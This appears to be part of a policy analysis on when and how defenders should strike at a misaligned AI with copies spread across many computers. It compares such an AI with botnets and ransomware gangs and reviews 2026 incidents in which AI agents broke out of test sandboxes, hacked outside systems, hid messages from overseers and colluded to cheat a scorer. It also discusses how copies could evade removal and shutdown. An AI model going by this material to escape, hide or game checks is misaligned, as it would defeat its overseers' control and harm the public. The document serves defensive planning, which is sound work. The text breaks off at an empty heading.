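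None of the twelve operations removed everything, and very few real operations do. TrickBot lost 94% of its servers, but its operators recovered within weeks. The attack on GameOver Zeus broke the botnet even though its operators remained free. Both operations were partial, so a planner who knows only that an operation will be partial can predict little about how it will end. Smeets and colleagues avoid this problem for ransomware by grading each intervention on its severity, scope, duration, reversibility and the signal it sends. Coverage, speed and follow-up are simpler criteria that also apply to operations against smugglers and sanctioned shippers.

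Coverage is most informative when it counts the assets that are hardest to replace, including those of the adversary's allies. For Emotet, these would have included TrickBot's infected computers. For a ransomware gang, they include its reputation, which a defender can try to measure. The defence think tank RUSI describes a framework, based partly on the LockBit operation, that tracks damage to a gang's brand instead of its machines.

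Speed is the time between the first action and the last, compared with the time the adversary needs to react. The team that took down GameOver Zeus prepared for months and then acted over a long weekend, which left the botnet's operators little time to use their backups. American officials trying to list Garantex's wallets could not keep up because the exchange changed them daily.

Whether follow-up can sustain an effect also depends on how long the effect lasts compared with how soon the defender can act again. The December 2022 booter seizures cut attacks by 20–40% for at most six weeks, and the next wave of seizures came about 20 weeks after the first. Averaged over those 20 weeks, the reduction was at most 6–12%. A new wave every six weeks could have kept attacks 20–40% lower only if each had worked as well as the first, and the second did not.

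## How a misaligned AI with distributed assets resembles these adversaries

Apart from the crabs, all the adversaries discussed so far were groups of people. Traffickers and booter operators can get discouraged, quarrel or go to prison, and they need customers. A misaligned AI running on many computers might be as hard to remove as they are, but partly for different reasons.

### The situation assumed

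An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run a copy. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools that let it run programs, send messages and carry out long tasks.

Suppose copies of a misaligned model are running as agents on computers they have rented under false names or broken into. They hold money in several accounts, and a few people help them, perhaps without knowing who is paying. The developer cannot switch the copies off because other people own the computers. A defender who finds some of the copies can remove only those.

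In November 2024, METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, a detailed account by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of how an AI might reach this position. In their scenario, somebody steals, leaks or publishes a capable model, and a copy starts running outside anyone's control. The copy earns money, buys computing power and starts more copies, until there are thousands or millions. They spread over many hidden clusters of computers to avoid a shutdown. Eventually, the population is large enough to do serious damage.

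Clymer and colleagues found no decisive barrier to this process. They estimated that agents with 5% of the market for one common type of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Agents without a legal identity would find it harder to buy chips, but they could probably use shell companies. The researchers also concluded, after talking to experts, that competent agents could hide most of their clusters. They were less sure that the scenario deserved priority, because AI agents might be able to cause a catastrophe without first building a large independent population.

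### What has changed since 2024

*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying weights out of a developer's systems, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping them running. It tests these abilities with 201 tasks. The researchers' employer, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported that the best models were consistently good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. The institute also cautioned that a model could pass every task separately and still fail to combine them.

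By October 2026 that gap had narrowed. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes and smart ovens. Models with up to 30 billion parameters completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger model, completed the whole process, as did stronger models. The tests were easier than a real attack because the researchers had removed some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

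Other researchers have built an experimental worm, a program that spreads between computers without human help, and used an AI agent to steer it. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that a full attack succeeds about 37% of the time. Most attempts would therefore fail, but a worm can try many machines. If attempts were independent, a worm that attacked five machines would capture at least one about 90% of the time.

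METR has examined what models could do inside the companies that build them. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, it worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic to study "rogue deployments", in which a model runs without its developer's permission. One tester spent three weeks at Anthropic working out how a malicious version of its model Claude might start one unnoticed. An AI hidden in its developer's data centre would have plenty of hardware, but a single owner could turn all of it off.

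### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. In each case, the testers had asked Claude to find a secret hidden on a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but they had misconfigured the test and Claude could reach the internet.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It had also tried and failed to find money to pay for a phone number. Another model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but when Anthropic re-ran that episode from intermediate points, the model usually continued the attack.

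Anthropic found that every incident involved a single copy of Claude pursuing its assigned task. None of the models worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. In a separate incident during a UK AISI test, Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The Hugging Face incident came closer to the situation assumed here because many agents cooperated. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents instead left messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. They also reached the internet through that server and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts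 AI models and datasets.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. Most often, they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could cheat on the test.

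None of these incidents involved an AI holding assets against its developers' will over time. OpenAI's agents held stolen credentials and had access to outside servers for several days without OpenAI knowing, but once OpenAI found out, it could stop the test runs and lock away the main model's weights. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) classes breaking into and out of computer systems as something AI agents have already done, and full escape as still hypothetical.

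### A failed clean-up at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident includes a small partial intervention. Agents had been leaving messages on the package server since 12 May, and on 4 July they overloaded it and caused an outage. OpenAI's security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server. The rebuild also erased the agents' message board, but the leaders of the response did not know how important the board was, although another team had noticed some of the messages in late May.

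On 8 July, agents found a new way onto the internet and started a new board by hiding messages in directory names. More than 50 agents posted on it within a few hours. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat that worked throughout the test, and by 11 July they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

The agents recovered from the clean-up and gained much more access than they had before it, but there is no sign that the clean-up backfired by helping them. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents stuck on them would have had the same reason to cheat without the clean-up, and they would also have had eight weeks of old messages to help them.

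The clean-up removed the messages and some of the agents' access, but left the model and the impossible tasks in place. OpenAI is the only source on how well the clean-up worked, because its agreement with METR and Redwood excluded that question.

### What such an AI would share with other entrenched adversaries

An AI with copies on machines under many owners would resemble a peer-to-peer botnet, with no single point where defenders could shut it down. Zhou and Freeman make this point about copies on household devices. It also applies to copies on rented servers in several countries, because each owner or court can act against only some of the copies. Defenders would probably find the careless copies first, so the remaining ones would be better hidden.

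Spare copies of the AI's weights would serve the same purpose as the domain that a booter operator registered in June 2018 and left unused until December. A stored copy needs a disk but no chips, and it sends no traffic that could reveal it. Defenders have not permanently removed the AI as long as one copy and the means to run it survive.

Defenders would also struggle to tell how much they had missed. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included the fourth case. It then scanned 481 million, flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other incidents as severe. Anthropic was searching its own records, and a defender looking for copies on other people's computers would have much worse information.

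An AI could learn from each intervention, as Garantex did when it began changing its wallets daily after the US sanctions. Copies that stay in contact can work out what the ones that disappeared had in common, then abandon the hosting companies, accounts or habits that exposed them. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries in a similar way in July, and within hours hundreds were using one agent's method of getting data out of Hugging Face.

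### Where the comparison breaks down

#### Copies that share goals

Copies with the same weights would probably have similar goals, so they might not fight one another as the Sinaloa factions did. That would spare the public a war between factions, and no faction would gain when a rival was weakened. But defenders would find it harder to create the kind of mistrust that drove affiliates away from LockBit.

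The July agents' behavior suggests that cooperation between copies would be strong but imperfect. Some ended their own runs early, risking failure, so that others could learn how the scorer reacted. Others refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Agents also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause.

The agents were also easily influenced. One stopped because it thought an attack was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted permission. Defenders might be able to exploit this by sending false messages, much as they poisoned the peer lists in GameOver Zeus. The opportunity may not last, since OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

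#### An opponent that defenders can test

Unlike police pursuing a cartel leader, an AI's developer can usually experiment on an exact copy of its adversary, because it keeps the original weights. It can run the model in a test, change one detail and see whether the model behaves differently. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 and found that stronger hints that the internet was real barely changed its actions, and that only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Copies of the AI would also share technical weaknesses, so a method that exposes one might expose many.

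This favours defenders, but a model may behave differently in a test than in real use. For this reason, Anthropic is cautious about applying its simulated results to the real world. Copies that have kept notes or retrained themselves since escaping would also differ from the original.

#### No customers to recruit replacements

Demand for cocaine or booter attacks draws in new sellers after a crackdown. A self-running AI has no comparable customers whose demand would create new copies, so it has to replace its losses on its own, which gives defenders an advantage.

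The advantage shrinks if the weights are public, because people can start new copies out of curiosity or for profit. It would also shrink if the AI sold a useful service, since its customers might protect it or pay for replacements.

#### The hardware each copy needs

A botnet program runs unnoticed on an ordinary computer, but a large AI model needs several powerful chips with fast connections between them. Suppose each copy needs eight chips and the AI controls 1,000, enough for 125 copies. If defenders remove 90% of the chips, the remaining 100 could run at most 12 copies. If those 100 are spread across sites with fewer than eight chips each, they cannot run any.

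An AI that pays for its computers can also shrink because it runs out of money. In a hypothetical case, each copy of an AI earns $2,400 a month and costs $2,000 to run. If the AI spends the surplus on more copies, it grows by 20% a month. A strike then removes half of its 1,000 copies and forces the rest onto better-hidden machines that cost $3,000 a month. Each copy now earns only 80% of its running costs, so the population falls by 20% a month and drops below 50 after 11 months. In this case, the partial strike causes a lasting decline instead of speeding up the AI's growth.

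Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also doubt that the largest models could spread unnoticed. Moving hundreds of gigabytes through a company's monitored network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic.

Smaller models weaken this point considerably. Zhou and Freeman got a 9-billion-parameter model to set itself up on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. *Personality self replicators* describes another possibility, an agent that copies only the text files that define its character, memories and instructions, about 50 kilobytes in total. It doesn't need to copy the weights because it uses a model that somebody else runs.

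| What spreads | What each copy needs | What helps defenders | What helps the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large model's weights | Hundreds of gigabytes and several powerful chips | Few suitable sites, conspicuous transfers | Each surviving copy is very capable |
| A small model's weights | A cheap household device | Slow, less capable copies | No central point to shut off |
| An agent's text files | About 50 kilobytes and access to a model | The model's provider can cut it off | Very easy to copy and store |

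A misaligned AI might use a few copies of a large model for planning and many small models on household devices to store backups and pass messages. Defenders who removed the large copies would do most of the damage to the AI that matters in the short run, even if thousands of small copies remained.

#### Learning in hours

The operators of Zeus took years to adopt a peer-to-peer design, and LockBit put its site back online in five days. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board on the same day that OpenAI recorded the server as rebuilt. Fast learning favours the AI because survivors could change their behaviour before defenders finish a first round of removals. This makes a slow series of small strikes an especially poor choice.

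But copies can only learn together if they can communicate, and when one suddenly goes silent, the others learn little about how defenders found it. A strike that also cuts the links between copies would therefore slow their learning. Defenders could also use AI to search for copies and analyse what they find.

#### Deterrence and bargaining

The December 2022 seizures closed 23 booters permanently, partly because some operators decided the business was no longer worth the trouble. Defenders can't count on copies of an AI to give up in that way. The threat of arrest cannot deter software, and the threat of deletion may not deter an individual copy if the others keep running. Defenders can still arrest human helpers.

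Bargaining might be more practical with an AI than with a drug market, where one trafficker's promise does not bind the next. If the AI's copies share goals and recognise a common decision, a deal with some might hold for all. But neither side could easily trust the other. Defenders could not check that the AI had declared every copy, and the AI would know that defenders might attack once it had disarmed. An offer would also need to leave the AI something to lose. ALPHV, for example, dropped its restraint when it had little future income at stake.

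### Is partial action worse than none?

Somebody who has read about Emotet, GameOver Zeus and ALPHV might conclude that a partial strike on such an AI would do more harm than leaving it alone. That argument relies on these premises:

1. Defenders cannot reach every copy.
2. The surviving copies can rebuild.
3. The strike teaches them how to avoid the next one.
4. The strike provokes harm that the AI would not otherwise have done.
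5. If defenders do nothing, the AI will not become much more dangerous.

The argument does not need both learning and retaliation, but at least one of them has to outweigh what the strike removes.

The premise that **defenders cannot reach every copy** would probably be true once copies were running in many countries. It was false in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents still depended on OpenAI's computers, and it might be false for text-file agents that all rely on one provider. Even where the premise holds, it supports the conclusion only weakly, because the team that broke the GameOver Zeus botnet did so without reaching its operators.

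**The surviving copies can rebuild.** A large model that has lost most of its chips or income might not be able to, but small models on household devices probably could. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of these small models to double over a period of days. If that period were three days, a strike that removed 90% of them would set the population back by only about ten days, though even a delay that short is not a backfire.

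It is very plausible that the surviving copies would learn from a strike how to avoid the next one, given how quickly OpenAI's agents shared discoveries. But copies that hide by communicating less, avoiding the best hosting companies and moving often will earn less and grow more slowly. The AI would then be harder to remove, but not necessarily stronger.

**A strike can provoke harm that the AI would not otherwise have done.** The closest precedent is the ransomware group ALPHV, but the evidence that the FBI's operation against it caused more attacks on hospitals is weak. One reason an AI might hold back is that it is waiting until it is strong enough to win. In that case, a strike brings the attack forward to a time when the AI can do less damage.

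Suppose an attack by the AI now would cause 200 units of harm, and an attack later, when it is larger, would cause 500. If the AI has a 60% chance of attacking later when left alone, the expected harm from doing nothing is 300, so striking is better even if it is certain to provoke the smaller attack. If the chance is only 30%, the expected harm from doing nothing is 150, and striking is worse. The two options break even at 40%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to estimate the real ones.

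For an AI that is still growing, the weakest premise is that **it will not become much more dangerous if defenders do nothing**. Demand limits how many booters or traffickers a market can support, so a market left alone may stay about the same size. An AI that spends its income on more copies of itself can keep growing until it runs short of hardware, money or places to hide. If the number of copies doubles every month, there will be 64 times as many after six months.

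The premise is more plausible for an AI that has already run short of hardware, or that wants only to keep running. If such an AI could do great harm but has so far refrained, removing a tenth of its copies would be a large risk for a small gain. Defenders could instead do nothing, or wait while they prepare a larger strike.

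## Global measures against a distributed AI

A larger strike would have to reach computers in many countries at about the same time, including some that the defenders had not found. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways the United States might attempt this: setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, shutting down the internet, or releasing programs that attack the AI. Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, chose them because each could conceivably have worldwide reach, and the United States might be able to carry them out alone and at short notice.

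The paper assumes an extreme case in which the AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or disconnecting an infected network from the rest of the internet. He also leaves out attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, and he excludes missile strikes and microwave weapons because they would be hard to use on a global scale. He expects some of the excluded measures to be critical to any overall strategy.

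### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse. In 1962 an American test 250 miles above the Pacific knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii, according to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*. Vermeer focuses mainly on the fastest part of the pulse, whose field can reach 50,000 volts per metre. At that strength, a one-centimetre wire picks up 500 volts, which can destroy small components connected to it, and longer wires pick up more.

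Fields this strong cover only a small area. A higher explosion reaches a wider area but produces a weaker field, so the weapon generally has to go off below 100 km to produce the strongest field on the ground. The pulse may then reach more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the peak field. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, equivalent to a circle 360 km across, gets more than three-quarters of the peak. A bigger bomb hardly helps, because beyond a certain yield the field stops getting stronger.

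The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, or 80 such circles, and Vermeer estimates that covering it would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would also have to be spaced out, because each one ionises the atmosphere, and it is not known how long the atmosphere takes to recover. A pulse affects a device differently when it is switched off, so an AI that noticed the first explosions might shut down some of its hardware before the next.

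Buildings weaken the pulse further. A windowless, metal-sided building reduces the field tenfold, so the one-centimetre wire inside would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Concrete and masonry provide less, but still significant, protection. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer suspects that large computing centres are among the better-shielded buildings, and thinks nobody could know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

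The electricity grid is more exposed because its lines are so long, so a pulse might black out a city while sparing many of the chips in a nearby data centre. Losing the grid would not necessarily stop those chips, since many data centres have their own generators. In July 2026 the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use theirs during a heatwave, leaving more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Generators need fuel, so a long blackout would eventually hurt the AI too, but hospitals and water systems would also run short of fuel.

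For this reason, Vermeer requires the pulse to do more harm to the AI than to people's ability to keep fighting it. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups could recover while people were still without the power, telephones and computers they needed to respond.

Other nuclear-armed states might also retaliate. Without prior communication, they would see American warheads going off and their own infrastructure failing, which would look like the start of a nuclear war. A strike on a few known sites would need far fewer weapons, but if the authorities knew where the sites were, they could probably just cut the power there. Vermeer concludes that an electromagnetic pulse may not be viable.

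### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and to break contact between existing copies. Vermeer considers three approaches, which a government could combine.

One approach is to attack routing, the process by which networks find paths to one another. The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separately run networks that announce to their neighbours the addresses they can reach. A small group of "Tier 1" providers form its backbone, and if they all withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic monitoring might reverse the change. A capable AI might also find paths through smaller networks. The US government could perhaps cut the country off from the rest of the world by controlling only the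 American providers, but copies of the AI would remain on both sides.

A government could instead attack the domain name system, which turns the names people type into numerical addresses. The top level of this system is 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine headquartered in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thinks this may be the more feasible target, although the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Other machines store recent answers, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. People would then be unable to reach most websites, but an AI could still connect directly to numerical addresses it had saved.

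The last approach is to disconnect the hardware. Networks pass traffic to one another in buildings called exchange points. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 of them, and companies have built or planned more than 600 undersea cables. A few places carry a large share of the traffic. By one estimate, 50–70% of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private links and many connections within countries would still work. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything in time.

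Slower connections would hurt some of the AI's activities much more than others. Copying a model with 500 gigabytes of weights takes about 67 minutes at a gigabit per second, but more than four and a half days at 10 megabits per second. Sending 50 kilobytes of text over the slower link takes 0.04 seconds. A partial shutdown could therefore slow the spread of large models considerably, but barely affect copies that only need to exchange short messages.

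The public would lose much more than websites, because payments, industrial control systems and public safety services all depend on the internet. In 2024, a faulty software update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, businesses and government offices (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). That accident involved one company's product, and the internet itself kept working.

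None of the three approaches would remove the AI from machines it already occupied, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet. Police cleared Emotet from infected computers in 2021 by sending them an update over the network. With the internet shut down, they would have had to visit each computer or persuade its owner to act.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which current and former officials and researchers faced AI agents spreading through the world's computers. Players in one exercise pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so the government would need a separate system it could trust. In all four, players wanted backups for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care. Some suggested asking civilians to destroy dangerous machines, but others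 warned that this could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

#### Turning it back on

Ending a shutdown could be as difficult as starting one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes an AI that splits its weights across household devices before defenders contain it. A small program monitors the news and restarts the AI when authorities begin to relax their measures. The AI would then return with whatever it learned from its first attempt. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting the measures without first removing the AI "essentially resets the clock" to the time before containment.

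Waiting would usually favour the AI, because every day of a shutdown deprives people of food, medicine and income, while a stored copy of the AI loses almost nothing. A shutdown could still be useful if defenders spent the time searching machines and repairing the flaws that let the AI in. Gruetzemacher notes that a government could leave the measures in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, but doubts that anyone would do so unless the damage was already close to existential.

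### Programs that attack the AI

Vermeer considers two kinds of program defenders could release against the AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the AI and delete them. Both would need to break into computers and keep running there. Vermeer thinks this would be achievable by the time an AI this dangerous existed.

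Digital vermin would also have to modify themselves to survive on different systems and withstand the AI's attempts to remove them. The defenders would want a way to switch the vermin off after the crisis, but the AI might find it and use it first. Even if the vermin worked, they could take computing power from hospitals, banks and the defenders' own search. If the AI then learned to remove them from its machines, it would keep its computing power while everyone else's computers slowed down.

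A hunter/killer AI would do less damage to other software if it worked as intended, but it would have to defeat the misaligned AI while staying under human control. Vermeer suspects these requirements may conflict. An AI that has to wait for approval or stay on certain machines could lose to one without such limits. But without those limits, the defenders might end up with two AI systems they could not control.

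Defenders could give a hunter/killer AI whole data centres, while its opponent might have only stolen or rented machines. Vermeer thinks this hardware advantage could make up for the restrictions if more computing power reliably makes an AI more capable. The advantage would matter less if the main difficulty were finding the hidden copies.

Vermeer considers these programs more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but highly speculative. The AI researcher Nate Soares told Vox that he broadly agreed with the paper but was even more sceptical about using AI to restrain AI. Gruetzemacher thinks the programs would be more useful for removing an AI after defenders have contained it, because the programs cannot quickly cut off the power, networks and hardware it depends on.

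A more limited program could avoid some of the conflict over control. It could search only computers whose owners had agreed, report what it found and leave deletion to people. It would be slower and would miss machines with hostile owners, but if it failed, it would not leave another self-spreading program behind.

The three global measures could also interfere with one another. Vermeer suggests combining them, starting with programs that attack the AI, then shutting down the internet, and using a pulse only as a last resort. But a hunter/killer AI could not reach new machines during a complete shutdown, and it might lose its own hardware to a pulse.

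### Harm to the defenders' own capacity

A strike can backfire even if it doesn't directly help the AI, because the defenders may lose too much of their ability to find and remove copies.

In a hypothetical case, an AI has 1,000 copies, and their number increases by 20% a month. Defenders remove a quarter of the total each month, so the population shrinks by 10% a month (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9). A global strike destroys half the copies but also leaves the defenders without power or communications, so they can remove only 5% a month. The remaining 500 copies grow by 14% a month (1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14). After three months there are about 741 copies, compared with 729 without the strike, and the gap keeps widening.

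The result depends on how quickly the defenders recover. If after two months they are again removing a quarter of the copies, the population stays about 20% below its no-strike path and the strike never backfires. A blackout might also slow the AI's growth. If growth fell to 5% a month while the defenders stayed weak, the population would hold steady at around 500, and the strike would take about seven months to backfire.

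If the defenders had not been removing any copies before the strike, they would have no removal capacity to lose, and halving the AI would set it back by almost four months. Global measures are therefore most likely to backfire when the defenders are already making progress. Vermeer considers a more desperate situation, in which the argument for a strike is stronger, but a failed strike would still leave people with fewer ways to survive.

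### What the paper concludes

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not work against an AI that has already spread worldwide, which makes prevention especially important, and that governments could reduce the risk by planning and coordinating in advance. He told Vox, "We have only bad options left to us." He considers an extinction-level catastrophe unlikely but thinks less extreme losses of control are likely enough to prepare for.

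The paper gives good reasons to doubt all three options, but it describes itself as preliminary. Its bleak result is partly due to its selection rules, which require that a single country be able to act worldwide at short notice and so exclude most precise measures. The conclusion is strongest for a government improvising in an emergency and much weaker for one that has prepared. Little criticism of the paper has been published, and Gruetzemacher, who engages with it most closely, was one of its peer reviewers.

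### Narrower measures

Gruetzemacher proposes escalating from isolating a single facility, to shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network, to widespread power cuts. Authorities would take a step only when the harm from the AI exceeded, roughly, the harm the step would cause. Partial network disruption can be worthwhile even though the AI would probably keep spreading in some places. Gruetzemacher recommends protecting food, medicine and power supplies in advance to reduce the damage and make leaders more willing to act.

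*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026) sets out a similar series of escalating measures for the United States and examines how each might fail.

| Measure | Who would act | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Developer or company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Disconnecting the AI or cancelling its login details | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
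| Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies run on other people's computers |
| Shutting down a facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, and a court order takes time |
| Ordering network companies to disconnect a facility | Network companies and exchange points | They miss a connection, or the legal authority is unclear |
| Cutting grid power | Utility or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

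Colgan and colleagues call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop". They found that backup power kept data centres running when the grid connection failed in two recent events. They also concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly enough, and that the realistic route was through the courts if companies would not cooperate.

Their ladder is most useful for a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that people can identify. In their example, a company adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking and runs it in a rented data centre. The AI breaks into a few hundred organisations and gives the company false records of its activity. Shutting down that one site might be enough to stop it. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that this would probably fail if the AI could move to new computers faster than people could find it and issue an order.

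Companies have also begun to build faster controls for their own systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI told its responders to pause suspicious activity unless they could identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a switch that blocks the login details an AI agent needs.

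These controls depend on detection, which is still unreliable. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring by running 40 simulated attacks ten times each, and that it caught eight of them every time and missed 20 every time. The test accompanied a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, so it may not reflect the current system.

Another proposal would build the control into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, suggested making advanced AI chips that work only with valid authorisation. Defenders could then stop unauthorised chips without knowing where they were or turning off hospitals or telephones. But the chips would have to resist tampering, and the scheme would not cover older chips or small models on household devices.

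The players in RAND's exercises also preferred targeted shutdowns, although some of their ideas for attacking the AI were as extreme as electromagnetic pulse weapons. Smith and colleagues report that the players rated the US government's ability to shut down machines such as robots and industrial controls as poor. The players wanted to know which systems were most at risk and which companies could turn them off. Some thought the machines might need physical off switches, which an AI controlling the software could not disable.

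## When to act against a misaligned AI

Most of these measures take time to prepare. Defenders who have found some of an AI's copies could strike immediately and miss the rest, or they could spend weeks searching for more copies, obtaining court orders and planning a joint operation. The later strike would reach a larger share of the AI's assets, but the AI might have more assets by then.

### The timing formula

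Suppose the AI has N₀ assets today and they grow at a continuous rate g. Coverage at time t is c(t), so a strike then misses a share 1 − c(t) and leaves this many survivors:

S(t) = N₀ · e^(gt) · (1 − c(t))

Differentiating shows whether waiting slightly longer helps. If c′(t) is the rate at which coverage is rising,

S′(t) = N₀ · e^(gt) · [g · (1 − c(t)) − c′(t)]

Waiting reduces the number of survivors when the bracket is negative, which means

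c′(t) / (1 − c(t)) > g

Waiting helps only while the share of the AI that defenders would miss is shrinking faster, in percentage terms, than the AI is growing. Small gains in coverage can therefore matter a lot late in the preparations. Raising coverage from 90% to 95% halves the missed share, just as raising it from 60% to 80% does.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strike would remove 60% of the AI's assets today or 95% in four weeks. Striking today leaves 40% of its current assets. If those assets grow by 10% a week, they will be 1.46 times their present size after four weeks, and a strike then leaves 5% of that, or about 7% of today's assets. If they double every week, they grow sixteenfold, and the later strike leaves 80% of today's assets. Both strikes leave the same amount if the assets grow eightfold in four weeks, or about 68% a week.

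The best date may also fall between the two. The table assumes that coverage rises quickly at first and then levels off. It gives survivors as a percentage of today's assets.

| Week of strike | Coverage | 10% weekly growth | 40% weekly growth | Doubling weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 22% | 28% | 40% |
| 2 | 90% | 12% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 94% | 8% | 16% | 48% |
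| 4 | 95% | 7% | 19% | 80% |

If the AI grows 40% a week, the defenders should strike in week three. Waiting another week would cut the share they miss by only a sixth, from 6% to 5%, while the AI grew by 40%.

The rule accounts only for the immediate future, so it can mislead when preparation advances in jumps. If coverage stays at 60% until a court order raises it to 95% in week three, following the rule means striking today, because coverage isn't rising yet. At 10% growth, waiting for the order would be much better.

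Growth rates could differ widely between types of AI. If small models on household devices doubled every three days, their numbers would grow fivefold in a week, so a week of preparation would be worthwhile only if it cut the share of copies that the intervention misses by at least 80%. A large model that has run out of chips would barely grow, so almost any gain in coverage would justify waiting.

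### What the formula leaves out

Delaying a strike gives the AI more time to do harm. Suppose each 1% of today's assets does one unit of harm a week. At 10% weekly growth, an AI left alone does about 464 units of harm in four weeks, compared with 186 if defenders strike today. Striking after four weeks leaves a much smaller AI, but total harm doesn't fall below that of the early strike until the ninth week. If the AI could do something irreversible in the meantime, leaving fewer survivors would do little to make up for it.

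The AI may notice the preparations, because searches, court filings and calls between governments can all leak. Suppose it would then scatter its assets, so that a strike in week four would cover only 20% of them instead of 95%. At 10% growth a week, that strike would leave 117% of today's assets. On average, waiting leaves the AI with fewer assets than striking today only if the chance of discovery over the four weeks is below about 30%, or 8.5% a week.

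**Uncertainty about the number of assets.** Defenders can calculate coverage only from the assets they know about. If the AI has twice as many and the search never finds the other half, coverage is 30% today and 47.5% in four weeks. At 10% weekly growth, striking today leaves the AI with 70% of its current number of assets, and waiting leaves it with 77%, so striking today becomes the better choice. Looking for unknown copies may therefore be a better use of time than preparing to hit known ones.

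An AI may need a minimum amount of resources to run, which can favour either a later or an earlier strike. An AI that cannot run on less than 10% of today's assets would survive the early strike in the 10% example but not the later one. But if an AI has ten chips and needs eight to run a single copy, removing three now is enough to stop it, at least until it finds more hardware. A month later it might have a hundred chips, and stopping it would mean removing 93.

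Acting against a misaligned AI has a cost, C, even if the alarm is false. If the threat is real with probability p, and acting would then prevent harm H, acting is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C. For example, if pausing a test costs $100,000 and would prevent $10 million of harm, the pause is worthwhile at any probability above 1%. If cutting a region's power costs $5 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm, defenders should be more than 50% sure. Waiting before cutting the power has an extra benefit, because more evidence may show that the alarm was false.

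### The case for acting early

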